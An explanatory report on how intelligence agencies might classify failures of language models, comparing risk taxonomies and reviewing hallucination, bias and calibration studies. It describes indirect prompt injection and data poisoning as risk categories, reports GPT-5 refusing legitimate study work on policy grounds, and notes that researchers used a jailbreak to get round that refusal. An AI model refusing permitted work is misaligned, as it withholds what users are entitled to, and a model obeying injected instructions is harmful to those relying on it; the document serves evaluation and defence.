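The MIT AI Risk Repository is much broader. Its researchers extract risk categories from published frameworks and code each one with two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records which entity caused the risk, whether it was intentional and when it arose. The domain taxonomy assigns it to one of seven subject areas, which are divided into 24 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports more than 1,700 coded risks in version 4, and the source frameworks listed in the version history add up to 74.

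Many of those 1,700 entries overlap, since many frameworks include the same dangers under different names. Many entries also have little to do with intelligence analysis, such as those about robots or AI systems that run scientific experiments. The repository is more useful for checking a draft scheme than for recording errors. Someone who has written 20 categories can search it for problems they forgot.

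That check is worthwhile because even the most thorough single framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them when the repository first appeared in 2024, according to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL). A narrow scheme can leave out risks on purpose, so a gap is not always a fault, but the result is a reason not to assume that one well-known list covers everything.

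The MIT AI Risk Initiative also runs an incident tracker, which it says classifies reported incidents by cause, type of harm, severity and effect on national security, among other things. General catalogues rarely include effect on national security, which is close to what an agency wants to know about consequences.

### Two schemes from researchers

Academic surveys classify risks more simply. De Maio, Di Gisi and colleagues (2025), in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, sort 17 vulnerabilities into three phases: training, inference (when the model responds to prompts) and deployment (when developers connect it to other software). They examine eight in depth because four earlier surveys had mostly neglected them.

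Hallucination was one of the eight neglected topics, although it was among the most frequently studied in the collected papers. It counted as neglected because few of the four earlier surveys, which dealt with security and privacy, had covered it. A classification built from the security literature alone may therefore omit the failure that analysts probably worry about most.

De Maio and colleagues considered 66 papers and counted 39 on inference, 18 on training and only 10 on deployment. An agency that buys a commercial model has the most control over deployment, so its engineers will find the least research on the phase they can change.

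The phases are also hard to separate in practice. In the brigade example, the model produced the wrong citation during inference, but the missing citation check is a flaw in deployment. De Maio and colleagues define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone or something can exploit to compromise security, privacy, integrity or trust. This definition fits a planted rumour better than an accidental mix-up, even though their list of vulnerabilities includes hallucination.

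In *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications*, written for the US Department of Defense (DoD), Yorkman and Reith of the Air Force Institute of Technology discuss intelligence processing among other uses. They divide risks into "vulnerability-centric" weaknesses within the model (data leakage, bias, misinformation and conflict with the department's policies) and "threat-centric" risks from adversaries (manipulated prompts and poisoned data).

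The division between threats and vulnerabilities is easy to teach, but it separates things that occur together. Poisoned data can do harm only if a system is vulnerable to it, and an adversary may cause a model to leak information. An agency that files each incident under one heading would lose part of the explanation. It would do better to record the vulnerability and, where there is one, the threat.

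Yorkman and Reith are more persuasive on the problems of moving defences from commercial to military settings. They argue that training a model on hostile prompts often fails to account for military language, and that software that monitors outputs may be too slow or inaccurate during a critical mission. Some defences also need more computing power than a remote base has. The categories, however, changed little in the move. An agency could likewise adopt a general category such as prompt injection but reject the standard defence against it.

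### A crosswalk from BENGAL

A crosswalk is a table that matches categories in one framework to those in another. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS and the EU's AI Act. The table below is a smaller, unofficial mapping of BENGAL's four topics, based on a comparison of definitions. The MITRE column shows only whether a problem is in scope, since the techniques change with each release. The MIT column uses the three causal codes.

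| BENGAL topic | Example | OWASP entry, 2026 | NIST attack type, 2025 | In scope for MITRE ATLAS? | MIT causal codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biases | A summary omits one side's account | Misinformation | None | No | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| Hallucinations | A summary credits a claim to the wrong report | Misinformation | None | No | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| Hallucinations | A draft turns "likely" into "very likely" | Misinformation, loosely | None | No | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
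| Safe information flow | An attacker extracts a secret from a model's training data | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Training Data Attacks (.037) or Data Extraction (.038) | Yes | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| Safe information flow | A user combines harmless answers into a secret | Sensitive Information Disclosure, loosely | No close match | Only if the user is hostile | Human, intentional or not, after deployment |
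| Imperfect or poisoned sources | An enemy corrupts the text used in training | Data and Model Poisoning | Data Poisoning (.013) | Yes | Human, intentional, before deployment |
| Imperfect or poisoned sources | A foreign service plants a false story that the tool later retrieves | Data and Model Poisoning, or Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Indirect Prompt Injection (.015), loosely | Partly | Human, intentional, after deployment |
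| Imperfect or poisoned sources | A retrieved web page contains hidden instructions | Prompt Injection | Indirect Prompt Injection (.015) | Yes | Human, intentional, after deployment |

In BENGAL, the row about the planted story belongs with imperfect or poisoned sources. OWASP has two possible entries, so the agency must choose one and record its choice, or different staff will file the same problem in different places. NIST's nearest type is a loose match because the story contains no instructions for the model. ATLAS covers it only in part, since the foreign service may be trying to deceive newspaper readers and may not know that the tool exists. The MIT codes depend on intent, so the agency should record the cause as unknown until somebody has established the intent.

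The first three rows have no match in NIST's taxonomy and are outside the scope of ATLAS. These rows concern balance, sourcing and uncertainty, which are central to Directive 203.

### Testing the fit

The general catalogues work best for hostile input. For example, OWASP, NIST and MITRE all name the attack in which a foreign website hides instructions in its text, and all offer defences against it, so an agency would gain little by inventing its own name. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP assumes that an attacker will eventually get past the model's own defences, and advises limiting what the model can do and where its outputs can go.

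Three other errors are harder to classify. The first is omitting the source of a claim from a summary. A report might read, "A driver who heard it from a colleague says the brigade will move on Monday," and the model might shorten this to "The brigade will move on Monday." The date matches the report, but the reader no longer knows that the claim is second-hand. OWASP's definition of misinformation covers this error because it includes incomplete and misleading output, but it also covers invented facts, biased summaries and much else.

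Using one label for different kinds of misinformation becomes a problem when an agency tries to measure improvement. For example, an agency might record 100 cases of misinformation in a year, of which 60 are invented facts and 40 are lost or wrong sources. It then installs a citation checker, and the next year's total is again 100. Because every case has the same label, the agency cannot tell whether the checker failed or whether it halved the sourcing errors while invented facts rose to 80.

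The second error is a misused probability word. A draft uses "very likely" for a move that the analysts give a 70% chance, which is only "likely" on Directive 203's scale. OWASP's 2025 entry on misinformation has a similar example, in which chatbots suggested uncertainty about medical treatments where there was none. But OWASP has no fixed scale for checking probability words.

Yorkman and Reith come closer with "misalignment", which includes output that may be factually correct but breaks an organisation's guidelines. That would cover a draft that puts a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, which Directive 203 forbids even if both are right. But they treat misalignment as a kind of misinformation, and such a sentence may contain nothing false. They also warn that asking a model to express its confidence often produces high error rates, so having it state a percentage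 would not solve the problem.

The third error involves facts that are secret only when combined. Suppose all of an agency's staff are allowed to see a building lease, a request for speakers of a rare language and a list of travel dates. Each is harmless alone, but a model that puts them together could reveal where and when an operation will begin. BENGAL has a research subtopic on detecting this.

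OWASP's entry on sensitive information disclosure is written for data that is already confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary, and none of the three facts is. An agency could argue that the combined answer is confidential and use the entry anyway, but a filter that checks documents one at a time would find nothing to block. NIST's privacy attacks include extracting data and working out whether a particular record was in the training set, but neither describes this case. Before writing its own category, an agency should check OWASP's separate 2026 guide to data security, which covers user prompts and final outputs as well as training data. It should also search the MIT repository, where some of the source frameworks deal specifically with privacy.

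### Adapting a general scheme or writing a special one

A general scheme has the practical advantage of a shared vocabulary. An agency that buys a model can ask the seller for test results on "indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015" without explaining its own terms, and it can compare an incident with public cases. New employees and contractors may already know the names. Mappings between the schemes also help security staff show which existing controls address which AI risks.

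A private scheme also takes a lot of work to maintain. An agency that had copied ATLAS into one in September 2025 would have had to review dozens of new techniques by May 2026. Private schemes also depend on the few people who wrote them, and those people may move to other jobs.

But an agency that borrows categories from a general catalogue also has to keep track of changes to them. The code "LLM07" meant System Prompt Leakage in OWASP's 2025 edition and means Misinformation in the 2026 edition. An agency that stored only the code would combine two unrelated problems in its statistics, so it has to store the year as well. OWASP also decides which categories to merge, rename or drop, and it will make those decisions for software developers, not for intelligence analysts.

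One argument for a scheme made specifically for intelligence analysis is that its categories can match analysts' existing written standards for sourcing and uncertainty. Classifying an error then shows which rule the draft broke, whereas a general category such as "misinformation" does not. A special scheme can also include risks that agencies are reluctant to discuss in public. If the scheme is kept secret, however, outsiders cannot point out missing categories, and allied services may record the same error differently.

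For most agencies, combining general and special categories makes more sense than using only one kind. They can borrow the names of attacks from the general schemes, which are detailed in this area and change fast. They can write their own categories for sourcing, uncertainty and combined secrets, since the rules on these are specific and change slowly. Each special category should carry its nearest general label so that the records remain comparable. The brigade error, for example, would be recorded as "claim credited to the wrong source", with "Misinformation, OWASP 2026" beside it.

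## Classifying false and unsupported outputs

OWASP's label "Misinformation" and the everyday word "hallucination" are both too broad to show an agency what to fix. Strictly, a hallucination is an output stated as fact that neither the model's sources nor the world supports, but people use the word for at least five different errors, all of which could appear in a draft about the missile brigade.

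| Error | Example in the draft | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "The brigade received 12 launchers in March." No report mentions a delivery. | Search every report, then outside records, for the claim |
| Real claim, wrong source | "The brigade has left its base," credited to report 4. Only report 9 contains the claim. | Open the cited report and look for the claim |
| Unsupported inference | "The brigade is preparing to attack." The reports mention only fuel deliveries and cancelled leave. | List the evidence and ask what else would explain it |
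| Outdated statement | "Colonel A commands the brigade." A successor took over in May. | Check the date of the source and look for later reports |
| Wrong confidence | "The brigade will very likely return by spring." The source's word was "likely". | Compare the wording with the source, and past judgements with what happened |

Models seem most prone to invent facts about real but obscure subjects. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about obscure artworks and research papers, and about made-up ones. The models often declined to answer questions about the made-up items but guessed about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data, enough for a guess to be right occasionally. Intelligence analysts deal with many obscure subjects, including deputy ministers, minor military units and small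 front companies.

When no report contains a claim, the checker should record it as unsupported, not false, because it may be a true fact that the model learned in training. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) measured how often models that were exploring a database added correct statements that the data did not support. The rate was zero for most models and averaged about 4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Such a statement is still a problem for an analyst, who cannot tell the reader where it came from.

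Wrong citations are more common, and giving a model a search tool only partly solves the problem. In their main test, Fan and colleagues asked models questions about law, medicine, research and coding, with two follow-up questions in each conversation. For every topic except coding, a program then opened the cited sources and checked the claims against them. On research questions, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a false or incorrect reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% but was still 29.5%. GPT-5.2 with search gave a false or incorrect reference for 6.4% of its claims, and 51.6% had unsupported content.

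One reason was that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, so they could not check the details. An agency whose archive is in readable text might do better. If a model cites report 4 for a claim that report 4 does not contain, the agency's checker should also search the other reports. Finding the claim in report 9 means that the model cited the wrong source, while finding it nowhere suggests that the model invented it. Software can do much of this checking, but not perfectly. The program agreed with human annotators on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

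Unsupported inferences often start from true statements. A model learns which things tend to appear together in text, so it can supply a familiar conclusion that the evidence does not justify. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested a dozen models in settings with known answers, such as chess games and simple grid worlds. The frontier models were almost always right about what they had directly observed, but made mistakes when working out what would happen next. In the brigade example, fuel deliveries and cancelled leave would also fit an exercise or an inspection. A careful checker would look for evidence that separates these explanations, such as ammunition leaving the depot.

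An outdated statement is harder to catch because it can pass a citation check. Colonel A's name does appear in the cited report. Outdated statements can arise because training data ends at some date, or because a retrieval system ranks passages only by similarity of meaning and ignores their age. If Colonel A held the post for six years, the archive will contain far more passages about A than about the successor. The checker therefore needs to know the date of each source and search for anything newer. Writing "as of March" in the draft also warns the reader that the statement may be out of date.

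Some errors of confidence are visible in a single sentence. A model may drop the word "likely" when it shortens a paragraph, or assign high confidence to a judgement that rests on one source. Other errors show up only over many judgements. An event with a 90% chance does not happen one time in ten, so a single failed forecast does not show that the model was overconfident.

### Why matching every sentence to a source is not enough

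Deleting every sentence that does not match a source would remove invented facts. As IARPA recognised in its BENGAL draft, it would also remove sound inferences, which make up much of an analyst's work.

For example, one report might list 24 launchers in the brigade, and another might place nine of them in a repair depot. A model could write, "At most 15 launchers are ready to fire." A strict filter would delete this sentence because no report contains the number 15, even though it follows from the two reports if both are current. The model could also write, "The brigade is probably not ready for a long operation." This judgement depends on an assumption about how long repairs take. The filter would delete both sentences, just as it would delete the invented delivery of 12 launchers.

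Such a filter also removes sound inferences, which is easy to miss. In a draft of 100 sentences, 60 might restate the reports, 30 might be sound inferences and 10 might be inventions. The filter removes all 10 inventions and gets a perfect score on a test of hallucination, but it also removes all 30 inferences. A fair test has to count both the sound inferences that a filter deletes and the inventions that it lets through. IARPA asked for tools that do well on both measures.

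An agency can avoid much of the conflict by checking reported facts and inferences differently. The model labels each sentence as a reported fact or an inference. For an inference, it also lists the reports it relied on and the assumption that connects them to the conclusion. Software can check whether those reports contain the evidence, and an analyst can judge whether the conclusion follows. This fits Directive 203's rule that readers must be able to tell reported information from judgement. An inference with no evidence listed should fail automatically, because otherwise inventions could pass as inferences.

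The listed reasoning may not be how the model reached its answer. This matters less to an analyst than to someone studying how the model works, because the analyst needs to know whether the evidence supports the conclusion and can judge the argument on its merits.

The distinction also affects how an agency should read published test results. Fan and colleagues exclude faulty reasoning from their definition of hallucination because they consider reasoning a separate ability that needs its own tests. A model with an excellent hallucination score may therefore still draw poor inferences.

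### Failures in cyber threat intelligence

Cyber threat intelligence is the study of hackers, their methods and their likely targets. As in other intelligence work, analysts combine partial reports, identify a likely culprit and forecast what will happen next. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested eight general-purpose models and seven specialised security models on 28 tasks, such as linking an attack to a group and recommending a software patch. They drew the tasks from four existing benchmarks and from public databases of real threats.

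To classify the failures, people examined a sample and drafted categories. A model sorted the remaining cases, and people inspected any it had marked "other", adding categories until no new ones appeared. Four models then voted twice on each case. The models disagreed or changed their votes on fewer than 1.8% of cases, and people decided those. The table shows the two most common subtypes in each class, using the shares that human annotators assigned. One case can involve several failures, so the shares for all 15 subtypes add up to more than 100%.

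| Class | What goes wrong | Most common subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The model treats things that appear together as if one caused or explained the other | Confounding factors such as geography (15.7%); over-represented sources (6.2%) |
| Contradictory knowledge | Sources disagree and the model handles the conflict badly | Conflicting reports (22.3%); old evidence against new (14.0%) |
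| Weak generalisation | The model does badly on cases unlike those in its training data | Unseen patterns (23.1%); training data with narrow coverage (21.8%) |

In one case of spurious correlation, a Microsoft security bulletin listed many software flaws, and a separate threat report mentioned one of them, PrintNightmare. GPT-5 wrongly inferred that hackers had used every flaw in the bulletin in the same campaign.

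Contradictory advisories about the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers led a system using the Qwen model to give false assurance that the patches were enough. Some advisories described the patches as a complete solution, while others warned that the hackers' hidden access could survive patching.

Meng and colleagues illustrate weak generalisation with the 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer product. The model did not forecast how far the damage would spread through suppliers to organisations such as the BBC, because it relied on the pattern of ordinary ransomware attacks with a single victim.

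These three classes describe causes, so an agency could record them alongside the five visible errors. The PrintNightmare mistake, for example, was an unsupported inference caused by a spurious correlation. The best remedy varied with the cause. Among general-purpose models, failures involving old and new evidence fell from 17.5% to about 4% when the researchers improved retrieval, such as by favouring recent, corroborated reports and showing their dates. Changing only the reasoning instructions cut them to about 10%. For failures involving confounding factors, changing the instructions worked better than improving retrieval. Failures involving unseen patterns were harder to reduce, and even with both remedies the rate was about 8% for general-purpose models and 11% for specialised ones.

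Meng and colleagues also propose a test that needs no answer key. Software changes details that should not affect the conclusion, such as the date or the victim's industry, and asks the model again. The consistency score is the share of altered versions that produce the same answer. If the model names the same hacking group for seven of ten versions, the score is 0.7. A low score may mean the model is relying on irrelevant details.

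Analysts need to apply this test carefully in intelligence work, because dates and places are often evidence. For example, a group that disbanded in 2022 did not carry out an attack in 2025. Meng and colleagues also recommend that models give more weight to newer evidence when reports conflict, which requires taking dates into account. An analyst should therefore choose which details to vary for each question.

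The percentages are also less certain than their decimal places suggest. Three of the four models that voted on the causes of failures were also being tested. The voting results were close to the human labels for most subtypes, but the figure for "overfitted reasoning", or reliance on memorised patterns, was 10.0% in the voting and 7.6% in the human labels.

### Failures in security investigations

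Errors can also build on one another during a long investigation. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 229 questions about 25 security incidents taken from exercises for training junior analysts. Each model worked as an agent, using forensic tools to examine evidence such as network traffic, computer memory and suspicious files.

The researchers, from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, rewrote questions that gave away part of the answer. One question, for example, was which address was responsible for a port scan, a search for ways into a computer. They changed it to whether there was any evidence of a scan and, if so, which address was responsible. Analysts could do the same, since a leading question encourages a model to supply evidence for something that never happened.

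Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, answering an average of 81.7% of the questions in each incident correctly, but it answered every question correctly in only eight of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 80.7% and answered every question correctly in five. The next table shows the percentage of questions each model failed.

| Model | Gave up | Wrong answer | Ran out of turns | Total | Leading cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
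| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.6 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 18.3 | Earlier failure |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 | 14.9 | 3.9 | 19.3 | Earlier failure |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.4 | 23.6 | 0 | 31.0 | Earlier failure |
| GPT-4o | 25.8 | 19.2 | 0.4 | 45.4 | Earlier failure |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 6.6 | 43.2 | 1.7 | 51.5 | Earlier failure |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 58.1 | 0.4 | 59.4 | Shallow investigation |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.2 | 35.8 | 0 | 62.0 | Earlier failure |
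| GPT-4o-mini | 24.9 | 46.3 | 0 | 71.2 | Earlier failure |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.4 | 42.6 | 22.7 | 76.7 | Endless repetition |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.2 | 40.2 | 34.1 | 83.5 | Endless repetition |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 | 23.1 | 62.9 | 94.3 | Endless repetition |

"Earlier failure" means a model could not answer one question because it had failed at a previous one. For instance, if it could not extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic, it could not answer later questions about the file. Jajodia and colleagues use "hallucination" only for answers that a model made up without evidence. By that definition, hallucination was among the three main causes of failure for only three of the 11 models. An agency that labelled all these failures hallucinations would probably choose the wrong remedy for most of them.

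Total failures fell by more than half between GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5, from 45.4% to 19.3%, but wrong answers fell only from 19.2% to 14.9%. Most of the improvement came from fewer missing answers. An analyst can see at once that an answer is missing, but has to check a confident answer to discover that it is wrong. The amount of checking analysts have to do may therefore fall much less than the overall failure rate.

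GPT-5 initially refused some of the study's work on policy grounds, so the researchers used a jailbreak to make it finish. An ordinary user might get more refusals. Solutions to the exercises were also available online, where models could have learned them. To reduce this risk, the researchers disguised the exercises and tried some newer ones. GPT-5 got 17 of 20 questions right on exercises published after its training data ended. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better than any in the table.

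### What recent measurements show

Models can now answer many more factual questions correctly than they could a year ago. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing company, launched a test of difficult factual questions in November 2025. Its score ranges from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones, and does not penalize declining to answer. At launch, the best models scored slightly above zero. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly.

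Those two numbers imply that Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, and partial answers or none to another 9%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct. By that definition, Fable 5.2's rate is more than 50% (12 divided by 21), while Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4%. Fable 5.2 therefore has a high hallucination rate even though it answers more questions correctly than any other model on the test. A low rate does not show that a model can answer many questions correctly, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.

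For questions about a closed government, a model's caution may matter more than its knowledge, because often no source contains the answer. But the test measures recall from training, not how accurately models use reports that an agency gives them.

Refusals can also change how models rank. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined about 40,000 coding responses from each of five models and counted mentions of nonexistent software packages. The share of package names that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. But GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate per response, 2.2%, mainly because it refused nearly a third of the prompts. An agency comparing models should therefore decide whether to count errors per claim or per request, and should report refusals separately.

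### How small error rates add up

A low error rate per claim can still leave most long reports with an error. If each claim has a probability p of being unsupported and the errors are independent, the chance that a report with n claims contains at least one is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 3% of a model's claims are unsupported, a little below the rates for software packages. The chance that a report with 40 claims contains at least one unsupported claim is then 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70%. If a reviewer catches 80% of the unsupported claims, the rate falls to 0.6% and the chance to 1 − 0.994⁴⁰, or about 21%. To get that chance below 5%, the reviewer would have to catch about 96% of the unsupported claims.

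Errors are often correlated rather than independent. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation. In the security investigations, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's errors were concentrated in fewer incidents than if they had been independent, partly because some incidents were harder than others. With an independent 81.7% chance of answering each question correctly, it would have fully solved about four incidents, but it solved eight.

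When errors cluster, fewer reports contain any, but those that do contain more. A 3% error rate across 100 reports of 40 claims each means 120 unsupported claims. If the errors were independent, about 70 reports would contain at least one. If all 120 were in ten reports, those reports would average 12 each. The 70% figure is therefore probably too high for many real systems, and an agency should count the reports that contain errors as well as the individual errors.

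The 80% catch rate also combines types of error that reviewers may catch at different rates. A reviewer who opens every cited report will find most wrong sources but may miss every outdated statement. An agency can measure the rate for each type by adding known errors of that type to practice drafts and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Comparing confidence with the record

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. Directive 203's scale allows a stricter test because it defines "very likely" as a probability of 80–95%.

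Suppose a model marks 50 judgements "very likely" and 35 of them prove true. That is 70%, which falls in the range for "likely". At least 40 should have proved true to match the wording, so the model was overconfident on this record, even if it cited its sources perfectly for every judgement. If 49 had proved true, the wording would have been too cautious.

Fifty judgements are enough to suggest that the model is overconfident, but not to confirm it. If each judgement had an independent 80% chance of being true, the model would get 35 or fewer right about 6% of the time. If the chance were 87.5%, the middle of the range, that would happen less than once in 1,000 trials. An agency could reasonably collect more results and have the model use "likely" for similar judgements in the meantime.

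It should also assess each subject separately. The 35 correct judgements might consist of 23 out of 25 on economics and 12 out of 25 on military movements. The economic judgements would then be right 92% of the time, as "very likely" requires, but the military ones only 48%. Weakening the wording for both would make the economic judgements too cautious and still leave the military ones overconfident.

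## Classifying bias and one-sided analysis

A report can pass every check for false and unsupported statements and still mislead its reader. Suppose a model summarises ten reports on the missile brigade and writes, "The brigade took delivery of fuel on Monday. On Tuesday its headquarters cancelled all leave." Both sentences are true and correctly cited. But the summary leaves out two other reports, which said the brigade's ammunition was still in its depot and that the brigade does the same things before an exercise every April. Someone who had read all ten reports would expect an exercise, while a reader of the summary might expect an attack.

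Order and wording can have the same effect. The model might mention the ammunition only in the last paragraph, or write that headquarters "abruptly" cancelled leave. A citation checker tests one sentence at a time, so it would miss the omission and the ordering. To find them, someone has to compare the summary with the whole file.

### How often a summary changes the decision

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on financial documents. GPT-5.4 mini cut 300 sections of company filings to about 4% of their length. Two other models read the full text and the summary separately, and judged each time whether the outlook was good, neutral or bad for investors. The summary led to a different judgement for 31.5% of the filings. Some of that was noise, since the judgement also changed for 7.0% of filings when the same model read the full text again.

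The summaries mainly lost context. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers put the missing context back into summaries that had changed the judgement, the original judgement returned in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of other facts restored it in only 16–19%. Telling the model from the start to keep caveats and comparisons cut the share of changed judgements from 31.5% to 21.2%.

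The readers in this experiment were models, but an experienced analyst might notice that something was missing. An agency could test this by giving one group of analysts the full file and another the summary, then comparing their judgements.

Summaries can also remove slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports this effect. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the older models tested changed the framing of about 15% of the texts they summarised. In news interviews, they turned negative framing neutral at least as often as the reverse. That may suit a newspaper reader, but an analyst could lose evidence. If a state newspaper calls a neighbour's government "bandits", the insult may be the most important thing in the article.

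### BENGAL's five kinds of bias

In BENGAL, IARPA defines bias as anything in a model's output that "might suppress or promote relevant content" and so mislead the user. McKinnon excludes the statistical sense of the word, in which a model fits its training data too closely or too loosely. IARPA lists five kinds of bias, followed by "etc.", but does not define them, so the table gives working definitions and invented examples.

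| Kind | Working definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | A recurring error of reasoning, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes first | The first report in a file predicts an attack, and the draft treats the next nine as details of that attack |
| Demographic | Treating people differently because of a group they belong to | Two defectors give the same account, and the draft calls it "credible" from one and "unconfirmed" from the other, who belongs to an ethnic minority |
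| Ideological | Favouring facts that suit a political position | A draft on sanctions lists the factories that closed and none of those that found new suppliers |
| Cultural | Interpreting behaviour by the customs of another society | A minister says "we will study it", a polite refusal in that country, and the draft reports interest |
| Temporal | Giving one period too much weight | The archive has far more on the brigade's old exercises than on its recent operations, so the draft treats a new deployment as an exercise |

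Temporal bias differs from an outdated statement, because every sentence in the draft may be correctly dated and still true.

Cognitive biases are common in models as well as people. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight of them, using 2.8 million responses, and found behaviour consistent with a bias in 17.8–57.3% of situations. Larger models showed less of this behaviour, and more specific prompts also reduced it, but by a smaller amount.

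The five kinds of bias overlap. The draft on sanctions could reflect a political leaning or just training data dominated by one country's newspapers. As with other errors, a reviewer should first record what the draft left out, put last or worded unfairly, and add the kind of bias once a test supports it. Most of the tests change one thing that should not affect the answer.

### Asking in several languages

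*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) changed only the language. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war, ten times each in 112 languages. The balance is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, and ranges from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian).

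The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The balance was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. The Sango score may be closer to zero because the models have a poor command of the language and give vaguer answers in it, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between Swedish and Mandarin. An analyst who asks in the language of the sources may therefore get a different assessment from a colleague who asks in English.

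A survey of political bias in language models has to separate a political leaning from a habit of agreeing with any statement. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired each proposition about US–China tensions with its reverse. A model that agrees with everything scores zero, because its two answers cancel out. Two models were equally prone to agree, but one was neutral and the other biased. All 11 models, including the American ones, leaned more towards China in Mandarin than in English.

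Researchers disagree about the cause of this bias. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training text, but has not traced any. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. They found that the bias arose in post-training, and that six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with the developer's own country or region. The effect also depended on language; the French model Mistral favoured France only when prompted in French. Even if an agency knows where a model was made, it therefore still has to test the model in each language its analysts use.

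### Swapping the countries

The best-known test of foreign-policy bias is *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, developed with the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The scenarios involve an "Actor A" and often an "Actor B", which software replaces with real countries. In one, Actor A rejects a border treaty with Actor B, and the model has to recommend either accepting the border or sending in troops. The substitutions produced 66,473 questions, which the researchers put to seven models.

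In escalation scenarios with two options, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States or Britain, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern held when the researchers kept only scenarios common to all five countries. A 2026 version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, added a DeepSeek model. According to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight models recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia.

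The results also depended on the options offered. When Jensen and colleagues added a middle course, such as a threat of force, models chose the most forceful option less often. Real policy papers usually include several middle courses, so rates from two-option questions probably overstate how often a model would recommend force in practice.

The same institutions then tested newer models on nuclear policy. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected about 380,000 responses. In a crisis, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of responses when the country was North Korea, 20% when it was Pakistan and 10% when it was the United States. Almost all of these recommendations were to threaten, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons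 in under 2% of its responses.

The United States received some of the most forceful advice in the first benchmark and the least forceful in the second. The models, scenarios and options differed, so the results do not contradict each other. But an agency should not label a model "hawkish on America's behalf" because of a single test.

Answers also varied when the prompt stayed the same. The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The figure was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Most of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came from prompts where it recommended a non-nuclear option in another run, so its problem is better described as instability than as bias.

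It is harder to decide whether different advice for different countries is a bias at all. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "bias": departing from an ideal, such as treating all groups equally, and departing from reality. The first meaning suits decisions about people, such as how far to trust the two defectors, while the second suits judgments about countries, because countries behave differently. Some of the nuclear models' answers for China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, which is relevant, although an analyst would still ask whether to believe it.

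Choi and colleagues therefore compared models' votes with the real voting record. Four small or older models voted on 66 failed draft resolutions of the UN Security Council in the role of each of the five permanent members. All four overstated British, French and American support for the drafts. GPT-4o-mini made China and Russia much more hostile than the record shows, while the other three models were close to the record for Russia and slightly overstated China's support. A general tendency to vote yes may explain part of the Western result, since the models also slightly overstated support among non-permanent members.

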